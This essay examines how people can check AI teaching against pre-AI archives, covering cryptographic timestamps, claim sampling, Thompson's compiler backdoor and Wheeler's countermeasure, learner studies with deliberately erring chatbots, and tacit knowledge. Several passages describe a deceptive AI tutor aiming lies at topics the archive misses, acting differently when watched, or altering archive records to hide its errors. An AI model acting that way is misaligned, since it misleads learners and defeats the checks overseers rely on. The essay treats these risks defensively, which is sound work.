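AI-written text appeared later in mathematics than in other fields, but its share is catching up. Ordinary detectors work poorly on formulas. The commercial detector Pangram caught only 32 percent of AI-written proofs when it worked from text extracted from the page. Huang and colleagues instead trained a detector on images of the page. It catches more than 82 percent of AI passages at a setting that wrongly flags one human passage in 10,000. By August 2026, it flagged 23.1 percent of the prose and 17.6 percent of the proofs in new mathematics papers, up from essentially none before 2023.

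AI text is most common in self-published books. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 ebooks from Amazon. Almost none of the books released between 2020 and 2022 contained AI text, but the share rose to 30 percent in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. Computer books were among the worst affected. The number of releases allows a rough check without a detector. Amazon's monthly releases of new ebooks grew from about 100,000 to more than 300,000, so if AI accounts for all of the growth, it accounts for about two-thirds of the books.

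*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels from 2023 to 2026, because a preview could miss AI text later in a book. It found that AI had written more than a quarter of the text in 20 percent of the novels, and a smaller amount in another 17 percent. None of the books had a statement on whether AI had helped to write them. Novels don't teach technical skills, but self-published repair guides are sold through the same channel with as little checking.

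The cut-off date also matters for hospital data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical work by 2024, and the text it writes stays in patients' records. If an AI-assisted report misses a small collapsed lung, later readers find "no acute findings" in the file. He and colleagues tested for model collapse in radiology reports by training models over four rounds, each only on the previous one's output. By the last round, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the reports. This was an extreme test, and mixing in human reports and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety. But a trainee radiologist who wants reliably labelled films of rare conditions has good reason to prefer the older files.

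Detectors can't replace the cut-off date because they depend on it. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that text put online since 2022 is entirely human-written, so most developers train their detectors on older documents as examples of human writing. If someone had tampered with those documents, the detectors would learn from the forgeries.

### How a cryptographic timestamp works

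A cryptographic timestamp proves that a file existed before a given time, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the institution that holds the file. It relies on a hash, a short number that a program computes from the file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches an existing file's hash.

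An archivist with eight pump manuals could stamp them all at once:

1. She computes the hash of each manual, which gives her eight hashes.
2. She joins the hashes in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and hashes each pair, which leaves four. She does the same again to get two, and once more to get one. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who devised it in the 1970s.
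3. She publishes the single top hash in a dated place where nobody can quietly change it.
4. Years later, a repairer wants to prove the age of manual 3. He needs the manual and three hashes: the one for manual 4, the one for the pair 1–2 and the one for the group 5–8. He hashes manual 3, joins the result to the hash of manual 4 and hashes again, then does the same with the other two. If he ends up with the published number, his copy matches the one the archivist stamped, down to the last comma.

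The number must be published where a forger can't change it. Most current services use a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, because thousands of computers around the world hold copies of it. An older method, which a company called Surety began using in 1995, was to print a hash every week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. A forger trying to backdate a file would have had to replace old newspapers in libraries everywhere.

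The method scales well. In early 2023 the Internet Archive held roughly 780 billion items, whose hashes would take up about 25 terabytes at 32 bytes each. The tree would also contain nearly as many joined hashes above the bottom row, and storing them avoids recomputing them for each proof. That doubles the total to about 50 terabytes, which would have fit on a few hundred dollars' worth of hard disks at the time. A proof for any one item would need only 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, because a tree with 40 levels above the bottom row can hold more than a trillion items. The archivist would still have to publish only one 32-byte number.

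The method also works for private documents. Someone who can guess what a document contains could hash the guess and look for a match among the hashes in another document's proof, but the owner can prevent this by mixing a secret number into each hash. A waterworks, for example, could timestamp its flood procedures today and keep them private until it had to disclose them.

### What the proof shows

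The repairer in the example has proved that his manual existed before the archivist published her number, but not who wrote it or that its torque settings are right. He also can't tell how much older the manual is than the stamp, because a manual from 1987 and a forgery from last week get the same stamp if the archivist processes them on the same day.

Digital signatures can fill part of this gap. An archive can sign a statement such as "this manual dates from 1987", and readers can verify that the statement came from the archive, though they still have to trust the archive to be right. If the archive also timestamps the signed statement, readers can verify when it was made. An intruder who takes over the archive's systems in 2031 can sign false statements with its key but can't backdate them to 2023, so readers can still trust statements signed and timestamped in 2023 as much as before.

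Hash methods also weaken with age. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256. Someone with that ability could have an archive stamp a harmless file and later present the other as the one that was stamped. An archive meant to last for decades will have to stamp its holdings again with a newer method before the old one fails.

### Cost, edited files and trust

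The 50-terabyte figure covers only the hashes. To compute them, a program has to read every byte of the files, and the Internet Archive holds more than 100 petabytes. A machine that hashes a gigabyte a second would need about three years, but a hundred machines would finish in under two weeks. Labour would probably cost more than hardware. Supporters of stamping the whole Internet Archive first estimated the cost at less than $100,000 a year. Critics replied that a single engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000, and the supporters accepted that their budget was too low. This objection matters little for relearning, because the collection would be far smaller. Scans of 3,500 technical books might take up 350 gigabytes, which one such machine would hash in about six minutes.

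Edited files cause more trouble, because any edit changes a file's hash and the old stamp no longer applies. This happens when an image host recompresses its pictures to save space, even though they look the same, or when a webpage shows a new advertisement. The usual solution is to keep the original file, prove its date and show that the difference is trivial. But somebody has to store the original as well as the stamp, which removes much of the saving. An archive of textbooks has to keep its originals anyway. It should stamp the page images as well as the text that software extracts from them, because a later program will extract slightly different text from the same page.

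Some critics doubt that stamping is necessary, because the Internet Archive already records when it captured each page and its staff are very unlikely to have backdated anything. Supporters agree that this makes stamping less urgent, but reply that an institution can change over the decades, a government can put pressure on it, and a single employee with a motive could alter a record. Intruders are also a danger. In autumn 2024 they stole the account details of 31 million Internet Archive users, although the organisation said that its collections were safe.

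The critics are probably right that most readers can rely on the dates the Internet Archive gives. Those dates are less adequate for people who distrust their AI systems. Thirty years from now, AI may well run the servers of every large archive, and it could hide its own errors by altering the records that people would use to find them. A timestamp that readers can check with a short program of their own would work even then.

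### Old books with new stamps

Most pre-AI material had no timestamp when ChatGPT came out, and it is now too late to add one that would prove the material is older. Among the exceptions are some 750 million of the Internet Archive's files, which the programmer Peter Todd stamped in 2017 with a single Bitcoin transaction, using a free tool called OpenTimestamps. Anyone who holds an unchanged copy of one of those files can prove that it is older than ChatGPT.

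Suppose a library scans its 2015 atlas of chest radiology and stamps the scan in December 2026. The stamp proves that the scan existed by then, but that is four years after ChatGPT's release, so a sceptic can still suggest that somebody used AI to change a caption in 2025. After the stamp, though, nobody can change the scan undetected. A forger in 2040 may have far better tools, but any forgery with a 2026 stamp must have been made by 2026, and investigators in 2040 would have fourteen more years of progress to help them spot it. A late stamp is therefore still useful, and it is more useful the sooner the library makes it.

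Evidence for the years before the stamp has to come from provenance, and paper copies are very useful for this. If two hundred libraries bought and catalogued the atlas in 2015, a forger would have to replace two hundred books. The date on the title page isn't enough, because publishers now print many older titles only to order, from a file they could have changed the week before. The library's record of when it acquired the book is better evidence.

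A librarian can then compare the scan with the printed book, but a spot check may not be enough. If a forger has altered one page of a 500-page book, a librarian who compares 100 pages at random has a one-in-five chance of finding it. Pages where a mistake could kill someone, such as a table of chlorine doses, need checking in full against several printed copies.

Digital copies can support one another in the same way, as long as they are independent. If a thousand libraries all downloaded a manual from one website in 2025, their copies count as only one piece of evidence, because any alteration to the website's file would appear in all of them. Copies that left the publisher at different times, such as on a CD-ROM in 2009 and in a download in 2016, are much stronger evidence if they match. Since the late 1990s, a Stanford project called LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe") has let libraries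 automate part of this work. Their computers regularly compare hashes of the same journal, and a library whose copy differs from the rest replaces it with a good one. Nobody can edit film over a network, so GitHub's film reels in Svalbard could be used to settle a dispute over whether code online has been changed.

Documents that exist in only one copy, such as the binder of procedures at the trainee's water plant, are the hardest to date. There is no other copy to compare the binder with, and a stamp from 2026 can't prove what it contained in 2021. The best remaining evidence is probably the memory of the people who used it. Operators who worked from the binder before the cut-off date could read it through, sign a statement that these are the procedures they followed, and have the plant stamp the statement together with a scan of the binder. They would need to do this before they retire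 or forget the procedures.

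## Can an archive show whether an AI is teaching correctly?

An archive can expose some of an AI teacher's errors, but it can't prove that the rest of the teaching is sound. How much it reveals depends on its coverage, meaning the share of the lesson's claims that it has any information about, and on whether the person checking can tell an error from a legitimate change. Learners could borrow a procedure from researchers who measure how often AI systems state falsehoods. The researchers wrote it for grading AI systems, usually with another AI doing the grading, so using it with old books would extend it beyond its original purpose.

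### Turning a lesson into a list of claims

Suppose the trainee at the water plant has an AI-written lesson on disinfection. She first breaks it into statements she can look up one at a time. Under the rules in *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for assessing long AI answers, each statement should contain one piece of information, make sense on its own, and keep any mistake in the original. The last rule matters because a helpful assistant might correct an error while copying it, without saying so. For the same reason, she shouldn't ask the AI that wrote the lesson to split it up.

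She then numbers the statements, picks some at random with dice, and looks each one up in the archive. *ElementCheck* (2026) sorts claims into those the evidence supports, those it refutes, and those for which there isn't enough evidence. For the trainee, these categories correspond to statements that the archive supports, contradicts or doesn't address.

Readers can easily mistake a source that doesn't address a claim for one that contradicts it. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) gives the example of a document that records the president eating at a restaurant on a Friday, which doesn't refute a claim that the president ate there on a Tuesday. Likewise, a manual for one dosing pump neither confirms nor contradicts a claim about another model. *ElementCheck* also counts a claim as undecided when one source supports it and another contradicts it. The trainee should list these conflicts separately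 because she can investigate them, as when an archive holds both a 1998 bulletin and its 2004 correction.

A learner can find some of the AI's claims almost word for word in the archive. Any old handbook on disinfection will state that chlorine kills germs more slowly in cold water. She has to work out other claims herself. Suppose the lesson says that a plant treating 10,000 cubic metres a day at 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre uses 20 kilograms a day. Probably no book contains that sentence, but a milligram per litre is the same as a gram per cubic metre, so she can multiply and get 20,000 grams, or 20 kilograms. She can't use the archive to check a claim that a sensor first sold in 2031 reads too low in winter, because the archive predates the sensor.

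An archive's coverage depends heavily on whether it includes claims that can be derived from the text as well as those stated in it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts a claim if the checker can correctly infer it from the evidence. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* is much stricter and doesn't even let the checker assume that London is in England. If derived claims count, the same archive covers less for a beginner than for a chemist, who can derive far more from it, even though beginners need it most.

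The procedure also needs some changes before it suits a trade. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) excludes instructions and suggestions from the claims to check. That is reasonable for grading an encyclopedia-style answer, but a lesson on running a water plant consists largely of instructions. To check "open the bypass before closing the inlet", the trainee would have to reword it as a claim about what happens if she closes the inlet first.

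Checking a sample of the lesson's claims can't reveal a missing warning, because there is no false claim to find. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, found a mild case. Six pieces of feedback discussed two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, without mentioning that Spearman's also works for ranked data such as school grades. Someone checking only what the feedback stated could have missed this. To catch such omissions, a checker can also pick random passages from an old textbook and see whether the lesson covers them.

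### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a share *f* of the lesson's claims is wrong, the archive covers a share *c* of all claims, and the trainee checks *n* of them. If wrong claims are as likely to be covered as right ones, each draw has a chance *fc* of landing on a wrong claim that she can look up. The chance that all *n* draws miss is (1 − *fc*)^*n*, so the chance of meeting at least one wrong claim is

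1 − (1 − *fc*)^*n*

Suppose 1 percent of the claims in an AI's course are wrong and the archive covers 60 percent of all the claims. A learner who checks 500 claims has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At five minutes each, the checks would take her about 42 hours, which is reasonable for a course she will rely on for years.

These inputs are invented, and there appears to be no published measurement of how much of an AI-written course an old archive covers. For the error rate, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms where experts supervised Google's LearnLM model and found factual errors in 5 of its 3,617 draft messages, or about 0.14 percent. At that rate, 500 checks would have a 34 percent chance of finding an error, and she would need about 3,600 to reach 95 percent. The comparison is rough because a message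 can contain several claims or none. Measuring the rate also required experts who could recognise a mistake, and the town no longer has any.

The table shows roughly how many checks give a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one wrong claim, again as an illustration.

| Share of claims that are wrong | If the archive covers 60% of the wrong claims | If it covers 6% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 250 |
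| 5% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The right-hand column is there because errors may well cluster where the archive is thin. An AI is probably more likely to be wrong about rare, local or recent matters, on which there are few documents of any age. A deceptive AI would choose such topics on purpose. If every wrong claim is on a topic the archive doesn't cover, she has no chance of finding one, however many claims she checks.

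Finding no errors therefore tells her little about the claims the archive doesn't cover. If she checks 500 claims, finds 300 of them in the archive and sees no errors, she can be fairly confident that no more than about 1 percent of the covered claims are wrong, but she has learned almost nothing about the other 40 percent of the lesson.

Random checks will probably miss a single dangerous error, just as a librarian's spot checks of a scan would. With the same coverage, 500 random checks have a 3 percent chance of finding one wrong chlorine dose among 10,000 claims, so she should look up every claim where an error would be dangerous.

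An AI may also disagree with the archive because the correct answer has changed since the cut-off date, for example because a regulator tightened a limit or a maker replaced a part. If 10 percent of the covered claims had changed in this way, the same 500 checks would produce about 30 disagreements where the AI is right and 3 where it is wrong, and the archive would not show which are which.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

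Programmers have faced a similar problem and solved it in one important case. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Most compilers are written in source code too, and are usually translated by an earlier copy of the same compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Thompson's Turing Award lecture, described how to exploit this reliance on an earlier copy.

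Thompson first altered a compiler so that when it translated the program that checks passwords, it secretly added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this change. So he added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was translating its own source and inserted both alterations. After translating this version once, he could delete the tampering from the source. Every later compiler would still contain it, and reading the source would not reveal it.

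A distrusted AI teacher could pass on an error in a similar way. If it teaches a false rule to the people who write the next textbooks, and the next AI is trained on those books, the error persists after everyone has forgotten where it came from. Asking the AI to check its own lesson is like translating the compiler with itself, because both rely on the thing under suspicion.

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) develops a test, first suggested by Henry Spencer in 1998, that uses a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case it has three steps:

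1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler whose machine code looks different, because the second compiler has its own way of translating, but which should behave exactly as the source describes.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it should be identical to the program from step 2, because both were produced from the same source by compilers that behave in the same way. If it contains Thompson's tampering, the two files differ, because the version from step 2 lacks it. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the test on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC. One of the four was a small compiler corrupted for the purpose, and the test detected the tampering.

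The test is exact because it checks whether two files are identical, which a computer can do in seconds, rather than whether two different programs always behave alike, which nobody can determine in general. It works only if a compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and most do, or can with the right settings. A compiler that passes the test could still be harmful, but its source code is an accurate guide to what it does, so people can find out by reading it.

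Textbooks have no equivalent, because a lesson isn't supposed to be an exact translation of a source text. Two excellent teachers writing about chlorination would differ in nearly every sentence, and both could be right, so somebody has to understand both texts to decide whether they conflict. Tables of calculated values come closest, since a reader can compare them digit by digit. Computers can also check mathematical proofs exactly, but most of what an operator needs to know is in neither tables nor proofs.

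Some of Wheeler's reasoning applies to archives. His second compiler can be slow and limited, and may even contain tampering, as long as the tampering doesn't affect the test. Similarly, an old textbook can be dull, incomplete and wrong in places and still be a useful check, provided its mistakes differ from the AI's.

That proviso is serious. Wheeler discusses a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification, yet their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. He replies that his test looks for deliberate, self-copying tampering, which two teams are very unlikely to produce by accident. The same distinction between honest error and deliberate tampering applies to teaching. An AI learns much of its chemistry from old textbooks, so it may repeat their honest mistakes, and the archive will then confirm them, just as the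 textbooks of 1950 would have confirmed the wrong number of human chromosomes. Old books are better for detecting deceit than inherited error, because a lie made up in 2040 is unlikely to appear in a book from 2015.

Agreement between sources counts for less when the sources are related, as when five textbooks all took a table from the same handbook. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes what may be the first public use of the test by someone other than Wheeler. Developers rebuilt a small compiler called GNU Mes on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, since the systems share many components.

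### Do learners notice when an AI teacher is wrong?

A learner with the right book at hand may not open it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the trainee's situation. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with a button under each answer and earn a small bonus for doing so.

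According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none. The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, though the gap is very large.

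Interviews suggested why the textbook helped so little. Many participants looked something up only when the chatbot contradicted what they already believed. That doesn't work for someone who knows little about the subject or has the wrong idea. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, partly because it wrote fluently. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors, which is mildly encouraging for people who distrust their AI from the start.

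Changing the chatbot's style has helped only a little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers made logical errors easier to spot but didn't lead learners to use other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effect on their learning was mixed. General warnings may do even less. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings made no meaningful difference to how medical students used feedback labelled as ChatGPT's when making a diagnosis. Those students already gave the advice unusually little weight, so a warning may not have been able to reduce it much further.

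People do notice when a tutor is always wrong. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve maths problems. One group got no feedback, and the other three got AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who already knew more maths were better at spotting bad feedback.

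The group whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than the group with no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and spent longer thinking the problems through. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. An AI tutor that errs once in a thousand messages gives learners far less reason for suspicion than either group had.

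Some errors also adapt to the learner. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to repair two faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots. Both chatbots had a hidden component that inferred what the user misunderstood, but one corrected the misunderstanding while the other agreed with it. With the agreeable chatbot, users corrected fewer of their false beliefs and did significantly worse at the task, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference. The study is small, but it shows how a teacher could mislead people about things they see no reason to look up.

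Even a learner who notices an error may not take it seriously. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they believed to be human or AI. Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor and usually explained them away or played them down, especially if the tutor admitted the mistake. One student's AI tutor approved an answer that said the opposite of what the code did. The student realised this only after seeing the model answers, and remarked that AI probably just doesn't remember much. The model answers exposed the error, as an archive is supposed to, but the student still drew no wider conclusion about the tutor.

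None of these experiments tested the procedure described above. The learners decided for themselves when to look something up, and most did so too rarely. The procedure picks claims at random instead, so a trainee who follows it should catch more than 15 percent of the errors she meets. If she caught only 15 percent, her chance of recognising at least one error in the earlier illustration would drop from 95 to about 36 percent. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the 2025 experiment with a group who must look up every tenth claim.

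### Can a novice judge a disagreement?

Even with forced look-ups, the trainee would still have to decide which three of her 33 disagreements are errors. If she has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, which is generous for a beginner, she would identify two or three of the real errors but also wrongly blame the AI for about six legitimate changes. More than two-thirds of her accusations would be false.

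The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this kind of problem in 2001, using the case of a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested that the novice could compare how well they argue, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. An archive is of little use for comparing arguments, because an AI can produce a persuasive reply to any passage a trainee shows it, and a book can't respond. It is more useful for comparing interests, because the people who wrote a waterworks manual in 2015 may have wanted to sell pumps but had no stake in deceiving a trainee in 2045.

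Goldman also pointed out that the number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their views independently. AI systems trained on one another's output have not done so. A novice can't easily judge the archive's track record by reading it, but she can sometimes settle a particular dispute with a physical test.

Beginners can also sort disagreements by the kind of claim involved. Legal limits, recommended doses and part numbers change, but the behaviour of chlorine in cold water doesn't. If the AI teaches that chlorine works faster in cold water and every old handbook says it works slower, either the AI or all the handbooks must be wrong, because no event since 2022 could explain the difference. If the disagreement is over a legal limit, beginners can ask when it changed and who changed it, then look for the regulation. But that regulation is newer than the archive, so they need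 evidence from outside the archive to authenticate it. A careful deceiver would therefore lie about doses and limits, where false claims would look like ordinary updates.

People also seem to find it harder to show that an answer is right than to believe it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with between 21 and 36 people each time. On the hardest of four maths problems, fewer than half of their answers were correct, and they were less confident that they could prove an answer than that it was true. The study had no control group and is too small to be strong evidence by itself. Still, a beginner faced with a persuasive AI and a terse old manual would be in a similar position to these participants.

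In the maths experiment, people who knew more were better at spotting bad feedback, and Li recommends keeping chatbots away from learners until they have the basics. The trainee could therefore learn basic chemistry first from old textbooks, where the archive is strongest, and turn to the AI only when she knows enough to challenge its answers.

### What a few checks can still do

The best reply to these doubts is that even partial checking is useful. If an AI is careless or its deception is crude, its errors will probably appear in many places, including ones the archive covers well. By the table above, 25 checks would probably catch an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time. Many of those errors would also contradict basic science, which even a beginner can see hasn't changed.

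Deceivers also make mistakes. Wheeler reports that another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, ran his altered compiler. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it translated itself. The users noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, possibly without ever realising what they had found.

Checks also restrict an AI that deceives more carefully, because lying about anything the archive covers becomes risky. The AI would have to limit its lies to newer or more obscure matters and keep them consistent with everything a reader could work out from the old books. Learners can tolerate many checks that find nothing, but a single confirmed lie could end every learner's trust in the AI.

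How much this deters an AI depends on whether it knows which claims people will check. A capable AI may have read most of the archive during training, and could easily work out what the archive doesn't cover. Wheeler's work suggests two defences. He notes that the people running his test can choose the second compiler after the attacker has acted. Similarly, the trainee should save a fixed copy of the lesson, and its hash, before she rolls the dice. A tutor that composes its lessons during the conversation is harder to check, because it could behave differently once it notices someone looking things up, so she should keep a full record of what it tells her.

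Wheeler also suggests using a secret, unreleased compiler, since an attacker couldn't prepare for it. The closest library equivalent is a set of paper manuals that nobody has scanned. An AI that has never seen them can't check which of its lies they would expose. This is a reason to keep some of an archive offline and unpublished, even though wide copying protects it better against loss.

None of this would reliably stop an AI that tells only a few well-chosen lies about equipment newer than the archive. For those claims, the town would have to find evidence elsewhere or do without the AI's help. The UK trial suggests that doing without it would make learning harder. Among pupils who got a question wrong, 91.2 percent solved it on the second attempt after talking it through with a human tutor, compared with 65.4 percent after a prewritten hint. Pupils tutored by the supervised AI did about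 as well as those with a human tutor.

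## Can people rebuild a skill from documents alone?

A town that stopped using its AI teacher would have to train its operators from old books and manuals. Even a complete and accurate set might not be enough, because experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. People pick it up from each other through practice. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but few could explain, and which parents don't teach with a list of instructions.

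The idea that "we can know more than we can tell" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political purpose. Some British scientists wanted the state to plan research, and Polanyi replied that much of what a scientist knows is too personal for any state to possess. His observation holds up regardless of his politics. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet Dennis reports that only people who had already built one could build another elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate.

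Later researchers used the idea to study how experiments spread between laboratories and whether countries could forget how to make nuclear weapons. Applying their findings to the town extends their work, because they weren't studying how people might relearn a skill that AI had taken over.

### Seven laboratories copy a laser

The classic study is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't.

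In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had got one working, even when those sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved somebody moving between laboratories for a long period. Visitors often went home, failed, and came back with more questions.

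Two of the people he interviewed had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. This suggests that a well-read librarian, or an AI that has only read about a craft, may not be able to stand in for a practitioner.

Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. The early papers were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something but never enough for others to do it. British universities saw one another as rivals, and their scientists often answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little.

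The builders also didn't know everything that mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone thought unimportant, and a Canadian visitor spotted this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

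Deliberate secrecy is less of a problem in a textbook, whose author wants readers to succeed, so the laser study probably makes old documents look worse than they are. Collins also warned that his case suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and the work was experimental. He did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Staff at an American university set out to follow it, but they first telephoned its writers to check the tolerances. A trainee using a 2015 manual in 2045 may have nobody to call. Collins published before it was known whether the university had succeeded.

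A failed attempt can also be hard to interpret. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow reported measurements on sapphire crystals that laboratories in Britain and the United States could not reproduce. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the resulting mistrust, although it calls the importance of tacit knowledge debatable. The measurements were finally repeated in the West after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other's laboratories. Until then, Western physicists couldn't tell whether the Russians were wrong or they themselves lacked the technique. A trainee who gets a bad result from an old procedure would be in the same position.

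### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

If some knowledge exists only in people, a society can lose it by not training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this idea to question the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They accepted that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but argued that weapons also depend on the skills of people who have designed and built them. If that work stopped for perhaps two generations, those skills might disappear, and rebuilding the weapons would require something like the original invention, even with the old documents.

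The version of the article in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, sets out three kinds of evidence. One is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. The 1942 plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering. Another is interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgement.

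A third line of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing atomic bomb design. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had sent scientists to work on the original project. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Britain's bomb also took longer than the original, and its design ended up different. Missing skill was not the only cause of delay, because the Soviet Union also had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war.

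MacKenzie and Spinardi called their evidence strong but not conclusive, and limited their thesis in three ways. People would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, which would give them confidence to persist, just as a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle is less likely to give up. They could also draw some of the skills from neighbouring civilian and military industries. Past programmes were large and ambitious, so a cruder and easier route might exist. They concluded that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense.

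The same history is fairly encouraging for people who want to recover a skill. The Soviet team had documents, trained physicists and the means to run tests, but no American designers to teach it in person, and it still recreated the skills it lacked. Dennis similarly concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. His example is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests failed, though inexperience was probably not the only cause, because its designers had also chosen to try unfamiliar designs and materials.

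Another criticism is that the thesis ties knowledge too closely to individual designers. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke studied how the American laboratories kept their judgements credible after nuclear testing ended in 1992. The laboratories rebuilt their expertise around computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which Sims and Henke described as a kind of repair. If institutions can do this while their staff come and go, a count of retired designers will overstate what has been lost. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats tacit knowledge as one part of a system that also includes materials and institutions. The operators of a town's waterworks would likewise need suppliers and a testing laboratory as well as know-how.

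One of MacKenzie's interviewees gave a reason to doubt that the repaired knowledge is as good as the original. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, the designers came to rely on their computer programs more and to trust them more. The interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A town could come to trust its AI in the same way once nobody remembered the times it had been wrong.

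### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped, and then needed more to refurbish the W76 warhead. The effort to make it again is probably the best-known case of a modern industry struggling to repeat its own work.

The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. When the refurbishment programme began in 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had few records of how its predecessors had made the material. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the production plant, leaving only a small pilot plant that could make test quantities.

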